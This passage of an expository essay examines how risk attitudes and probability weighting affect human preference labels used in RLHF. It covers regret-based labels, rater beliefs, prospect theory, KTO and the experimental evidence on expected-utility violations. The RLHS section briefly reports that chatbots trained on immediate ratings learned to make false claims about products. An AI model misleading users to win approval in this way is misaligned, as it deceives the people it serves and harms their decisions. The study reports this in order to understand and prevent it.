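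Even if they are right, a developer could not predict choices between policies from riskless utility alone. Suppose a rater's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.6 and 0, and a policy gives A two thirds of the time and C one third. The policy's expected utility is 0.67, so she should prefer it to a sure B. But if she treats the 2/3 chance as 0.51, she prefers B. This probability weighting is also part of her attitude to risk, and it cannot be inferred from her judgements about sure outcomes.

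### Evidence from health

The same question matters in practice to health economists, who score states of health to compare treatments. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that policymakers have used scores derived from gambles to decide questions that don't involve gambles, such as whether to treat elderly or young people first.

In 1999, Peep Stalmeier and Thom Bezembinder asked people about different percentages of time spent with migraine, and compared their judgements of strength of preference with their sure equivalents of gambles. According to Abdellaoui and colleagues, the two measures gave similar results after a correction for probability weighting. This result matters because most of the evidence on the question concerns money, and health is closer to the kinds of harm a bad medical answer could cause.

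Researchers more often compare standard gambles with *time trade-offs*. In a time trade-off, a person might say that ten years with chronic pain are as good as seven years in full health, which gives chronic pain a score of 0.70. In a standard gamble, she might say that living with the pain for sure is as good as an 85% chance of full health and a 15% chance of death, which gives it a score of 0.85. Standard gambles usually produce higher scores, as in this example, but the difference doesn't necessarily measure caution about risk.

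But the score of 0.70 assumes that every year of life is worth the same to her. If the utility of a life in full health is instead proportional to the square root of its length, the same answer gives a score of $\sqrt{0.7}\approx 0.84$, and most of the gap disappears. Han Bleichrodt argued in 2002 that probability weighting and loss aversion also make the two scores differ. Comparing the scores is therefore a poor way to tell whether people have one utility or two, since these effects can create a difference or cancel each other out. To predict choices between gambles from trade-offs, researchers first need to know how people value time.

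### The same people's choices between bundles and lotteries

Judgements of strength depend on introspection, and nobody in the French experiment received what they chose. *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice* (Chung, Glimcher and Tymula, 2019) used choices with real consequences. Sixty people at New York University picked a favourite drink and snack, such as milk and chocolates, and received eight of each. They then made over 300 choices about gaining or losing some of these goods, and the researchers carried out one choice, selected at random.

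Some choices were between sure bundles, such as four drinks and four snacks or one drink and seven snacks. Others were between lotteries, such as a 40% chance of four chocolates or a 10% chance of seven, each with one box of milk for sure. The researchers described the ranking of bundles with the function

$$V(x,y)=\big[\beta x^{\rho}+(1-\beta)y^{\rho}\big]^{1/\rho}$$

and the utility in lotteries with a power $x^{\alpha}$, after allowing for probability weighting. For losses, they used the same formulas with a minus sign in front.

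The outer exponent in $V$ does not affect the ranking of bundles. Without it we have a sum with one term for each good, so $x^{\rho}$ measures the Debreu value of $x$ drinks. If people averaged this value when they considered lotteries, each person's $\alpha$ would equal her $\rho$. These are the estimates for the group as a whole:

| | Bundles ($\rho$) | Lotteries over drinks ($\alpha$) | Lotteries over snacks ($\alpha$) |
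|---|---|---|---|
| Gains | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Losses | 1.47 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The numbers for bundles and lotteries are fairly close for gains but lie on opposite sides of 1 for losses. When people chose between bundles, each further item lost hurt more than the last, so they preferred to spread their losses over both goods. Each further item lost hurt less in lotteries, so they took risks to avoid losing anything. About half of the participants individually showed both patterns. The lottery result is also a problem for any bound that assumes a concave risky utility, since 46 of the 60 people had a convex one for losses.

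The results for individuals give less support to the idea that sure choices predict choices between gambles. For gains, the correlation between the two curvatures was 0.18 among the 41 people whom Chung and colleagues could classify on both tasks. For losses, it was 0.12 among 51 people. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The estimates from lotteries over drinks and over snacks were almost perfectly correlated, so people's attitudes to risk were consistent across the two goods. With so few people, however, the true correlation for gains could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47. Sure choices might have some predictive value, but probably too little for a developer to identify which raters are cautious.

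Chung and colleagues conclude that the standard models, in their usual form, cannot explain both kinds of choice. In *Transforming Ordinal Riskless Utility into Cardinal Risky Utility*, Wakker (2022) replies that the contradiction depends on treating $V$ as cardinal. If $V$ only ranks bundles, a single utility function can account for both the bundle choices and the lottery choices.

For example, someone who ranks bundles of two goods by $\sqrt x+\sqrt y$ also ranks them by $(\sqrt x+\sqrt y)^2$. Suppose she must choose between four of each good for sure and a gamble with an even chance of eight of each or nothing. If she judges gambles by the average of the first function, the sure bundle is worth 4 and the gamble about 2.8, so she takes the sure bundle. If she uses the average of the second, both are worth 16 and she is indifferent. Either function could be her single utility function for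 both bundles and gambles. Wakker's reply therefore preserves the idea that people have a single utility function, but it implies that their choices between bundles do not reveal how concave it is.

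## When a single response or trajectory is itself a gamble

The methods so far treat each response as a sure outcome. But people often ask chatbots for advice, and the results of following it can be uncertain. Suppose a user with £10,000 asks where to put it. One response recommends a savings account. Another recommends shares in a single company, which the rater thinks have a 60% chance of rising to £15,000 and a 40% chance of falling to £5,000. At those odds, the shares would be worth £11,000 on average. A rater who still prefers the first response has turned down a gamble whose average is higher than the sure amount, as a risk-averse person would.

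When the results of following a response are uncertain, a rater who compares two responses is choosing between lotteries. Ordinary datasets can therefore contain some information about attitudes to risk, for instance in comparisons of answers about whether to buy a share or delay an operation. To extract it, we need to know what the rater expected to happen and what she thought she was judging.

### Risky advice and unreliable advisers

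Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about a hernia. One response advises surgery now, another advises waiting three months, and a third wrongly says that a hernia never needs treatment. A rater ranks waiting first, surgery second and the false claim last. Her preference for waiting over surgery reflects her attitude to the risks of operating and of delaying.

Her ranking doesn't show how she feels about the chatbot's own randomness. One policy might always advise surgery, while another advises waiting 90% of the time and makes the false claim 10% of the time. Her ranking is consistent with preferring either policy, for the same reason as in the example of the correct answer, the "I don't know" and the harmful error.

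We could connect the two attitudes with further assumptions. A policy is a lottery over responses, and each response is a lottery over consequences, so a policy is also a lottery over consequences. If we knew all the probabilities and the rater's risky utility for every consequence, we could calculate which policy she should prefer. But this works only if she cares only about consequences, so that a 1% chance of death from a chatbot's mistake is as bad to her as a 1% chance of death from surgery. She might hold the chatbot to a stricter standard. We would also need many labels on advice to work out her utilities, since each label gives only one inequality.

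### Judging the decision or the result

The same question arises for trajectories. Suppose a rater compares a recording of a car that takes a short road along a cliff and arrives safely with a recording of a car that takes a longer road inland. She might prefer the first because the car arrived sooner, or reject it because the driver took a foolish risk.

The usual model assumes that she judges what happened in the recording. If the car is in state $s_t$ at time $t$ and takes action $a_t$, the return of a trajectory $\tau$ is

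$$G(\tau)=\sum_t r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for each step. Her choices then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with returns as the scores. The agent that Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz tested in gridworlds interprets labels in this way.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that raters instead judge how good the decisions were. Let $V^*(s)$ be the expected total reward from state $s$ onwards if the agent always acts as well as possible. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected total if it first takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible after that. The regret of a trajectory is

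$$\text{regret}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

and raters tend to choose the trajectory with less of it. A perfect decision has zero regret even if it turns out badly. Buying a lottery ticket has positive regret even if the ticket wins.

Suppose that arriving by the short road is worth 10, arriving by the long road is worth 8, and falling off the cliff is worth −30. Rocks knock 10% of cars off the short road, however well they are driven. A safe trip by the short road returns 2 more than a trip by the long road, so a rater who judges results picks it 88% of the time. But taking the short road has an expected return of only $0.9\times 10-0.1\times 30=6$, which is 2 less than the long road's, so a rater who judges decisions picks the long road 88% of the time.

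Only the second rater's labels contain information about gambles. Knox and colleagues show this with a choice like the one in Wang and colleagues' example, between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to lead to a win or to a loss of 10. Without noise, raters who judge results give the same labels whether the win is worth 11 or 9. Raters who judge decisions prefer both risky trajectories, even the one that ended in a loss, to the safe one if the win is worth 11. If it is worth 9, they prefer the safe trajectory to both. With enough comparisons at different odds, labels on decisions could determine a cardinal utility.

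Knox and colleagues found that the regret model predicted people's labels better than the return model did. This suggests that raters care about where a trajectory leaves the agent, not only about the points it collected on the way. But the trajectories came from a delivery game in which nothing happened by chance, so the result cannot show whether raters would excuse a good decision that ended badly. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or results, depending on their training and the interface.

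### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Regret compares an action with the best possible behaviour, but a rater may not expect the agent to behave that well. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) replaces $V^*$ and $Q^*$ with the values that would follow if the agent acted as the rater expects it to. Its example is also a choice between a short cliff road and a longer, safer one.

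Suppose no rocks fall, so a car leaves the road only if its driver makes a mistake. A rater compares two clips, one for each road, that end just after the car turns onto it. With perfect driving the short road is worth 10, so the regret model predicts that she prefers it. If she thinks this agent would drive off the cliff on 10% of trips, the short road is worth 6 to her and she prefers the long one. This label depends partly on the agent's own unreliability, unlike a label on a piece of medical advice. But it reflects only the mistakes she expects after the turn, not her opinion of a policy that picks its road at random.

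In this model, beliefs matter only for what comes after the clip. If a clip shows a complete trip and nothing happens by chance, the values of the intermediate states cancel and the trip's score depends only on its return. To account for somebody rejecting a completed trip because the car might have slipped, we have to treat the choice of road as a single decision and the rest of the drive as a gamble.

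*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. A rater who reads part of a solution may prefer it because she expects it to end well, and her preference may reverse if she expects it to end badly.

Dandekar and colleagues also argue that raters should hold whichever beliefs produce the labels that train the best agent. If the agent will never drive perfectly, labels that assume perfect driving can teach it to take the cliff road and fall off. For clips of a single action, they prove that if a rater's estimate of one action's value is wrong by $\delta$, the trained policy's expected return is at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ below the best achievable one, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is at most ten times the error. The proof assumes noiseless labels and a policy that follows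 all of them. In simulations, the best agents usually came from beliefs close to the ideal ones.

They then tested whether beliefs affect real people's labels. They recruited 259 people for a study about driving, primed some to expect safe driving and others to expect unsafe driving, and analysed 46 people per group. The two primed groups gave different labels (p = 0.015). The effect size, a Cliff's delta of 0.31, means a random member of one group scored higher than a random member of the other 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from people who received no priming. Beliefs about the agent therefore influence labels, but the evidence comes from comparing two opposite kinds of priming.

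### Teaching raters what to judge

If people can judge either decisions or results, developers could tell them which to do. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this with a game in which a delivery vehicle earns 50 points for reaching its destination, loses a point per move, and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. They first taught everyone the rules and the scoring. They then tried to push some people's labels towards the return model and others' towards the regret model, and compared each group with a control group:

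| Intervention | People per group | Closer to return model? | Closer to regret model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display each path's return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Teach them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In the last row, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group said which path had better immediate outcomes, and a third said which path reflected better decision-making. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that people who had learned to calculate regret were too tired to apply it in a new game. But the control group in that experiment already followed the regret model fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

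These games involved no chance, so the team also ran a version with tunnels that send the vehicle to a random exit. Entering a tunnel close to the destination is a bad decision, but the vehicle can get lucky. With ten people per group, asking about decision-making did not significantly shift labels towards the regret model. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people take lucky results into account, but it significantly shifted their labels towards judging decisions.

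These results show that people can follow instructions about what to judge, at least when someone teaches them the method. They are weaker evidence about gambles, because only the tunnel experiment involved chance and its one significant effect was unintended. The researchers also gave participants the scoring system, so the experiments could not reveal how much risk participants would accept for themselves.

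Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting labels on both results and decisions. An annotator can then label winning a lottery as a better result than losing it, and still label buying the ticket as a mistake.

### Caution, pessimism or a rule

Suppose we know that a rater is judging the choice of road, and she rejects the cliff road. She may be risk-averse, think crashes are likely, or follow a rule against driving next to an unfenced drop.

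Put her risky utility on a scale where a crash is 0 and a safe arrival by the short road is 1. Let $u$ be the utility of a safe arrival by the long road, and let $q$ be the probability of a crash on the short road, as she sees it. The short road has an expected utility of $1-q$, so she rejects it if $u>1-q$. Here are three possible raters:

| | Believed chance of a crash ($q$) | Utility of long road ($u$) | Expected utility of short road | Choice |
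|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 10% | 0.95 | 0.90 | Long road |
| Eli | 35% | 0.70 | 0.65 | Long road |
| Fran | 1% | 0.95 | 0.99 | Short road |

Dana is much more cautious than Eli. She would take the short road only if it were at least 95% safe, while he would accept 70%. They give the same label because he is more pessimistic. Dana and Fran have the same attitude to risk but give opposite labels.

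A rejection shows only that $u+q$ is greater than 1. Repeating the question doesn't help, even if we trust the Bradley–Terry model. The long road's advantage is 0.05 for both Dana and Eli, so they would also make mistakes equally often.

Gus, a fourth rater, gives the same label as Dana and Eli, but he does so because he follows the rule about unfenced drops, so we can't infer anything about his $u$ or $q$ from it.

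Developers don't always need to know which explanation is right. If they trust a rater's beliefs and only want the car to choose between these two roads, they can copy the rater's choice. But if Eli is wrong and the real chance of a crash is 10%, he would want the car to take the short road. Copying his label would then make the car more cautious than he wants.

### Inferring what a rater believes

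Mistaken beliefs can also distort what a learner infers about goals. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a rater wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid. She wrongly thinks that a robot leaving the left edge reappears on the right, so she prefers a path that goes left. If the learner knows the true layout and uses the regret model, it concludes that she values something on the left.

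Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by the rewards in it plus $V(s_T)$, the future reward the rater expects from its last state. The learner estimates the rewards $r$ and $V$ separately and doesn't assume that $V$ is accurate. In a simulation on a grid, two raters shared a goal, but only one believed that the grid wrapped around. After about 15,000 comparisons, the method recovered nearly the same rewards from both.

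For the cliff road, this method would put the rater's estimate of 6 into $V$. That number combines how likely she thinks a crash is with how bad it would be. To estimate how bad a crash would be, the learner needs clips that show crashes. It would still have to assume that she ranks gambles by their expected total reward, which is one of Marklund and Van Roy's axioms.

They argue that raters can compare long trajectories instead of lotteries. A trajectory that spends 90% of its time in a good state and 10% in a bad one has the same average reward as a lottery with a 90% chance of always being in the good state and a 10% chance of always being in the bad one. But someone could accept a life in which one day in ten is bad and still refuse a 10% chance that every day will be bad. This preference is a kind of risk aversion, and their axiom rules it out.

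Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, analyse what a learner could infer if it knew the rater's beliefs and she could report a numerical value for whatever she sees. Suppose she rates the turn onto the cliff road at 6, and we know she believes the chance of a crash is 10%. If arriving is worth $a$ and crashing is worth $c$, then $0.9a+0.1c=6$. Both $a=10$, $c=-30$ and $a=8$, $c=-12$ satisfy this equation. If she also gives a 10 to the same road with a solid barrier, where she thinks a crash is impossible, then $a=10$ and $c$ must be $-30$.

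Lang and Forré prove a general version of this result. The learner can work out the value of every trajectory if the rater's beliefs about what she sees are varied enough for the learner to solve all the equations. But they concede that nobody can describe a person's beliefs exactly, and their proposal to approximate those beliefs with large AI models is preliminary. The equations also depend on her ratings being averages of the utilities she uses for gambles.

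### Showing the result or stating the odds

A response that gives advice can change what the rater believes. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained two shopping chatbots using another language model as the rater. One learned from judgements made straight after the conversation, and the other from judgements made after the rater saw a simulated result of the purchase. They then asked 200 people to each shop with one of the chatbots for a product with a required feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Each person rated the service from 1 to 5, found out whether anything they had bought met the requirement, and rated the service again.

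| | Chatbot trained on immediate judgements | Chatbot trained on judgements after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Rate at which buyers regretted their purchase | 64% | 23% |

In simulations, the first kind of training taught chatbots to make false claims about the products. People may therefore prefer risky advice only because the response made the risk look small.

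Showing raters the result removes this problem, but it also removes the information about risk. Suppose the rater who compared shares with a savings account sees simulated results before each label. She prefers the advice to buy shares in the 60% of simulations where they end up at £15,000, and the savings account in the other 40%. The advice to buy shares wins 60% of the comparisons however risk-averse she is, because she never has to judge the gamble.

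Developers could instead state the odds and leave the result open, as decision analysts do when they ask about explicit gambles. If we tell the raters that the short road has a 10% chance of a crash, and they believe us, Eli switches to it and Dana does not. At 3%, Dana switches too. The crash probability at which each of them switches is $1-u$, so a few questions would reveal how cautious they are. Gus would reject the road even if we told him that a crash was impossible, so we would know not to read his labels as caution. But this method works only if raters also treat a stated 10% as 10%, and the French students' choices between gambles suggest that people often don't.

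## Whether people maximise expected utility at all

If people don't treat a stated 10% as 10%, rewording the questions will not solve the whole problem. Every method so far estimates one number per response and relies on the assumption that a person values a policy at the average of those numbers. Even if a developer found the numbers exactly, a rater who violates the independence axiom could still prefer the policy with the lower average, and no set of scores for single responses would predict all her choices.

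### The Allais and common-ratio patterns

The French economist Maurice Allais described the best-known violation in 1953. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, use it as evidence that people are rarely neutral towards risk. It consists of two choices, and we can picture each option as a draw from 100 tickets:

| | 89 tickets | 10 tickets | 1 ticket |
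|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | \$1 million | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| First choice, risky option | \$1 million | \$5 million | \$0 |
| Second choice, safer option | \$0 | \$1 million | \$1 million |
| Second choice, riskier option | \$0 | \$5 million | \$0 |

Most people take the safe million in the first choice and the riskier option in the second. But within each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same whichever option she takes, and the other 11 tickets are identical across the two choices. Someone who maximises expected utility takes the safer option in either choice if

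$$0.11\,u(\$1\text{m})>0.10\,u(\$5\text{m})+0.01\,u(\$0),$$

so she should take it both times or neither time.

The *common-ratio effect* is a simpler version. In 1979, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 3,000 Israeli pounds for sure and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the sure amount. When both chances were divided by four, making the choice one between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance at the larger prize. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first majority choice requires $u(3000)>0.8\,u(4000)$, and the second requires the opposite.

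### Rank-dependent utility and prospect theory

Economists have explained these patterns with the idea that people distort probabilities. In *rank-dependent utility*, which John Quiggin introduced in 1982, the distortion applies to the chance of getting an outcome at least as good as a given one. With outcomes $o_1,\dots,o_n$ ordered from best to worst, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$V(\pi)=u(o_n)+\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\big(u(o_k)-u(o_{k+1})\big)\,w\big(P_\pi(o_k\text{ or better})\big).$$

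The weighting function $w$ increases from $w(0)=0$ to $w(1)=1$. If $w(p)=p$, the formula is the same as the expected utility formula used earlier to explain stochastic dominance. Because $w$ is increasing, a policy that dominates another still has the higher value, so a ranking of single responses is still enough to tell which of the two people prefer, even if they distort probabilities.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed a specific weighting function in 1992:

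$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\big(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

Their median estimate for gains was $\gamma=0.61$. With this value, a 90% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.71, and a 1% chance gets a weight of more than 0.05.

Suppose a rater weights probabilities in this way, and that the correct answer (A), the honest "I don't know" (B) and the harmful error (C) again have utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. She first compares B for certain with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of C. She then compares the same options with the chances of B and A cut to a quarter, so that B has a 25% chance and A has a 22.5% chance, with C as the outcome otherwise.

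| Choice | Value of the option with B | Value of the option with A | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| B for sure, or 90% A | 0.80 | 0.71 | B |
| 25% B, or 22.5% A | 0.29 × 0.8 = 0.23 | 0.28 | A |

Based on her utilities alone, we would expect her to take the option with A both times, since 0.9 is more than 0.8 and 0.225 is more than 0.2. No value of $u(B)$ lets expected utility predict both of her choices, because the first requires $u(B)$ to be above 0.9 and the second requires it to be below 0.9.

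Asking her about one gamble is not enough to solve the problem. She is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with a probability of about 95% and C otherwise. A developer who assumed expected utility would conclude that $u(B)=0.95$, and would then wrongly predict that she prefers a 25% chance of B to a 22.5% chance of A.

Her preferences also conflict with the averaging in RLHF. If two policies have the same expected score, so does any random mixture of them. This rater finds "always B" as good as a policy that gives A about 95% of the time and C otherwise, but she prefers either to a coin toss between them, which she values at only 0.77. The weighting also makes the last few errors matter more to her. If a policy gives A 90% of the time and C 10%, removing the first nine percentage points of errors adds an average of about 0.02 per point to its value, while removing the last point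 adds about 0.09.

*Prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's theory of choice under risk, combines probability weighting with a second idea, that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In the 1992 version, a change of $x$ has the value

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{0.88}&\text{if }x\ge 0,\\-2.25\,(-x)^{0.88}&\text{if }x<0.\end{cases}$$

Losses therefore count 2.25 times as much as gains of the same size. To value a lottery, we weight the gains by rank, starting from the best, and the losses separately, starting from the worst. The 1979 version instead weighted each outcome's probability on its own, which leads to absurd results. Since $w(0.5)$ is about 0.42, someone who did this could value an even chance of £99 or £100 at about £84, and so prefer a sure £90.

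For chatbot responses, the reference point is hard to identify. A rater who relies on a chatbot may count "I don't know" as a loss because she expected a correct answer, while a rater who expected nothing useful may see it as neutral. A label that ranks "I don't know" below a correct answer does not reveal which reference point the rater used.

### Offensive outputs

When comparing text generators, people may have a reason to violate independence that is unrelated to distorted probabilities. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, treat each generator as a lottery over texts. They point out that researchers who compare generators by averaging people's ratings of single texts assume that those people obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

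Suppose a company prefers generator X to generator Y, and neither produces offensive text. It then mixes each, in the same proportion, with a third generator, Z, which sometimes does. If any share of offensive text leads to public outcry, lost users or a lawsuit, both mixtures may be unusable. The company would then be indifferent between them, although the independence axiom implies that it should still prefer the one containing X.

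This example is plausible, but the company could still be maximising expected utility over something other than single texts. Suppose a chatbot answers 10,000 questions and one offensive answer would cause a scandal. If one answer in 1,000 is offensive, a scandal is almost certain, and halving the rate only lowers the probability to about 99.3%. Reducing the rate from one in 100,000 to zero removes a risk of nearly 10%. A company that minimises the chance of a scandal would therefore care much more about the second improvement, even though it prevents far fewer offensive answers.

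The company's preferences violate independence if each lottery is over a single response, but satisfy it if each lottery is over everything the chatbot will produce. The company may therefore be rational, but the usual training objective still can't represent its preferences. That objective adds up scores for single responses, and a fixed penalty for an offensive response can't make the first offensive response in a deployment matter more than the second.

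Ethayarajh and Jurafsky think averaging ratings is safer when no output could make a system unusable. Their example is machine translation with hired translators as judges. For open-ended tasks, they would rather ask annotators about whole systems.

### Kahneman–Tversky optimisation

In 2024, Ethayarajh, Jurafsky and three colleagues published Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a training method based partly on prospect theory. It doesn't need pairs of responses, only a label for each response that marks it as desirable or undesirable. The method defines an implicit reward as the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model is to give the response than the reference model was:

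$$\hat r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The reference point $z$ is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is the average of $\hat r$ over the trained model's own responses. Training then maximises the average of

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\hat r-z)\big)&\text{for desirable responses},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z-\hat r)\big)&\text{for undesirable ones}.\end{cases}$$

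For desirable responses, the S-shaped function $\sigma$ is concave above the reference point and convex below it, like the value function in prospect theory. The number $\beta$ controls how soon the curve flattens, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable labels count.

KTO assumes this attitude and doesn't measure it. A rater who marks a response as desirable has not compared any lotteries, so Ann, who is cautious, and Ben, who is not, could give identical labels. Developers choose the curve and its settings, and they often use $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ to correct for an imbalance between the two kinds of label. The "gains" and "losses" are changes in the log-probability of a text, not benefits and harms to the user. KTO also leaves out probability weighting, the part of prospect theory that produces the common-ratio effect.

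In its creators' tests, KTO performed as well as or better than methods that use pairs, with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. These results are a good reason to use KTO but weak evidence about attitudes to risk, because the flat ends of its curve reduce the influence of labels that are very hard to fit. That would help with noisy data however people feel about gambles.

### Random errors and the common-ratio effect

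If people's departures from expected utility reflect their real attitudes toward risk, developers who average utilities are giving them policies they don't want. But if the departures are errors, averaging the right utilities might serve people better than copying their choices. To tell which they are, we first need to know how much of the evidence for them comes from random noise.

Noise can look like the common-ratio effect. Suppose a rater maximises expected utility, with $u(B)=0.95$, and makes random errors that follow the Bradley–Terry formula. For her, the expected utility of B for sure is 0.05 higher than that of a 90% chance of A. If we cut both chances to a quarter of their original values, to 25% and 22.5%, the gap shrinks to 0.0125. If the log-odds of her choice are 20 times the gap, she picks the option with B 73% of the time in the first case and only 56% in the second. Her choices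 shift in the direction that prospect theory predicts even though her preference stays the same.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid this problem by asking people to name amounts of money. For example, they might ask what guaranteed sum is as good as an 80% chance of \$30, and what sum with a 20% chance is as good as a 16% chance of \$30. Someone who maximises expected utility gives the same answer to both. In an online experiment, the 900 participants showed no systematic tendency to value the two differently in the way the common-ratio effect implies. The same participants also made ordinary choices between lotteries, which showed how noise can produce the effect in people with no underlying preference for it.

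This result seemed to overturn decades of evidence. But in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) argue that valuations have problems of their own. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of money and she values a gamble at 4 units of utility, or £16. If random error is equally likely to raise or lower her valuation by 1 unit, she names £25 or £9, averaging £17. If the error is 2 units, she names £36 or £4, averaging £20. Her average answer therefore depends on the size of her errors, which can differ between the two questions. McGranaghan and colleagues had acknowledged that averages can mislead, and also proposed counting how often one valuation exceeds the other. Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that this count can also mislead if the errors in the two answers are related in certain ways.

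They prefer to look at majorities. On their test, the common-ratio effect occurs only when most choices favour the sure option and most then favour the riskier option after the cut. Noise in the example above never causes this, since it brings the rater closer to 50% without taking her past it. They applied the test to two bodies of data:

| | 143 earlier studies | Experiments by McGranaghan and colleagues |
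|---|---|---|
| Majority switches as the common-ratio effect predicts | 41% | 10% |
| Majority switches the other way | 7% | 10% |

The difference between the columns may come from the choice of amounts. Earlier experimenters usually picked a sure amount close to the gamble's average, where a switch is most likely. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated how a person who follows prospect theory would respond to 3,645 pairs of choices with widely varying amounts and probabilities. The simulated person switched in only 383 of them. So people could weight probabilities in every decision and still look like expected utility maximisers in most of them.

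Their test is more reliable when one person repeats a choice than when a group's choices are pooled. Suppose 60% of people prefer the sure option and pick it 88% of the time, while the other 40% strongly prefer the gamble and almost never pick the sure option. The sure option then wins about 53% of choices. If everyone maximises expected utility with Bradley–Terry noise, cutting both options' chances of paying out to a quarter reduces that share to about 42%, so the majority choice switches even though nobody's preferences violate independence.

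But such a mixture would not explain Kahneman and Tversky's original result. If 80% pick the sure option at first, then with this kind of noise at least 56% would still pick the safer option after the cut, but they found that only 35% did. Only a much more flexible kind of noise could explain the difference. It seems likely that some people really switch, though probably fewer than the older literature suggested.

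Prospect theory may still describe people's choices inaccurately. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, studied both of Allais's patterns across many combinations of probabilities and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility explains. A developer who replaced expected utility with Tversky and Kahneman's formula might therefore still have an inaccurate model.

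### Whether people stand by their choices

One way to find out whether a violation is a mistake is to show it to the person who made it. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 participants, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first presented six axioms, including independence and transitivity, as rules with coloured circles in place of lotteries. Participants could have a rule applied to a later choice or choose for themselves. To check that people weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also included the opposite of each rule, such as "if A beats B and B beats C, then C beats A".

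Participants accepted the axioms about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They accepted independence 83% of the time and its opposite 14% of the time. They then made 33 choices between lotteries taken from earlier studies that had found many violations. Of those who had accepted independence, 75% violated it at least once. Across all the axioms, people who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who had not.

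Finally, the researchers showed each participant her conflicting decisions side by side. She could change her choices, withdraw her support for the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was:

| Response to a conflict, all six axioms | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the axiom | 47% |
| Gave up the axiom | 13% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% |

People were therefore more than three times as likely to side with the axiom as to reject it. But these figures combine independence with rules that hardly anyone disputes, such as choosing a lottery that is better in every respect. The third row is some evidence against the view that violations are mistakes, because those participants had seen the conflict and still kept their choices.

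Seeing a rule beside a choice that breaks it may also persuade people to follow the rule. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes this method and its main rival as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck made the screens neutral to reduce any such pressure. But in a shorter online experiment on independence, they found that people with lower scores on a test of careful reasoning were more likely to revise their choices to fit the axiom. We might have expected the opposite if people revised because they understood their mistake.

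Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, tested whether people's choices change without any teaching. They gave 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 decisions about lotteries five times, with no feedback. By the last round, 40% made choices that fit expected utility perfectly, nearly twice the share in the first round. Practice seems to remove some violations, which suggests that those were errors. But most people's choices still didn't fit the theory perfectly in the last round.

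### Similar patterns without risk

People might also misjudge lotteries because they find it hard to combine several amounts and probabilities into one value. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained \$25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one random box. In the "mirror" version, she received the average of all the boxes, which for this set is \$22.50 for certain. A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values this one at \$18 has made a mistake.

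The experiment concerned the *fourfold pattern*, in which people tend to be cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses but seek risk with unlikely gains and likely losses. Kahneman and Tversky explained this pattern by probability weighting. Oprea found it in lotteries, as expected, and found it about 97% as strong in mirrors. People who showed it strongly in one also tended to show it strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62, and only 14% of participants showed it in lotteries but not in mirrors. He concluded that much of what economists call probability weighting is mistakes caused by complexity.

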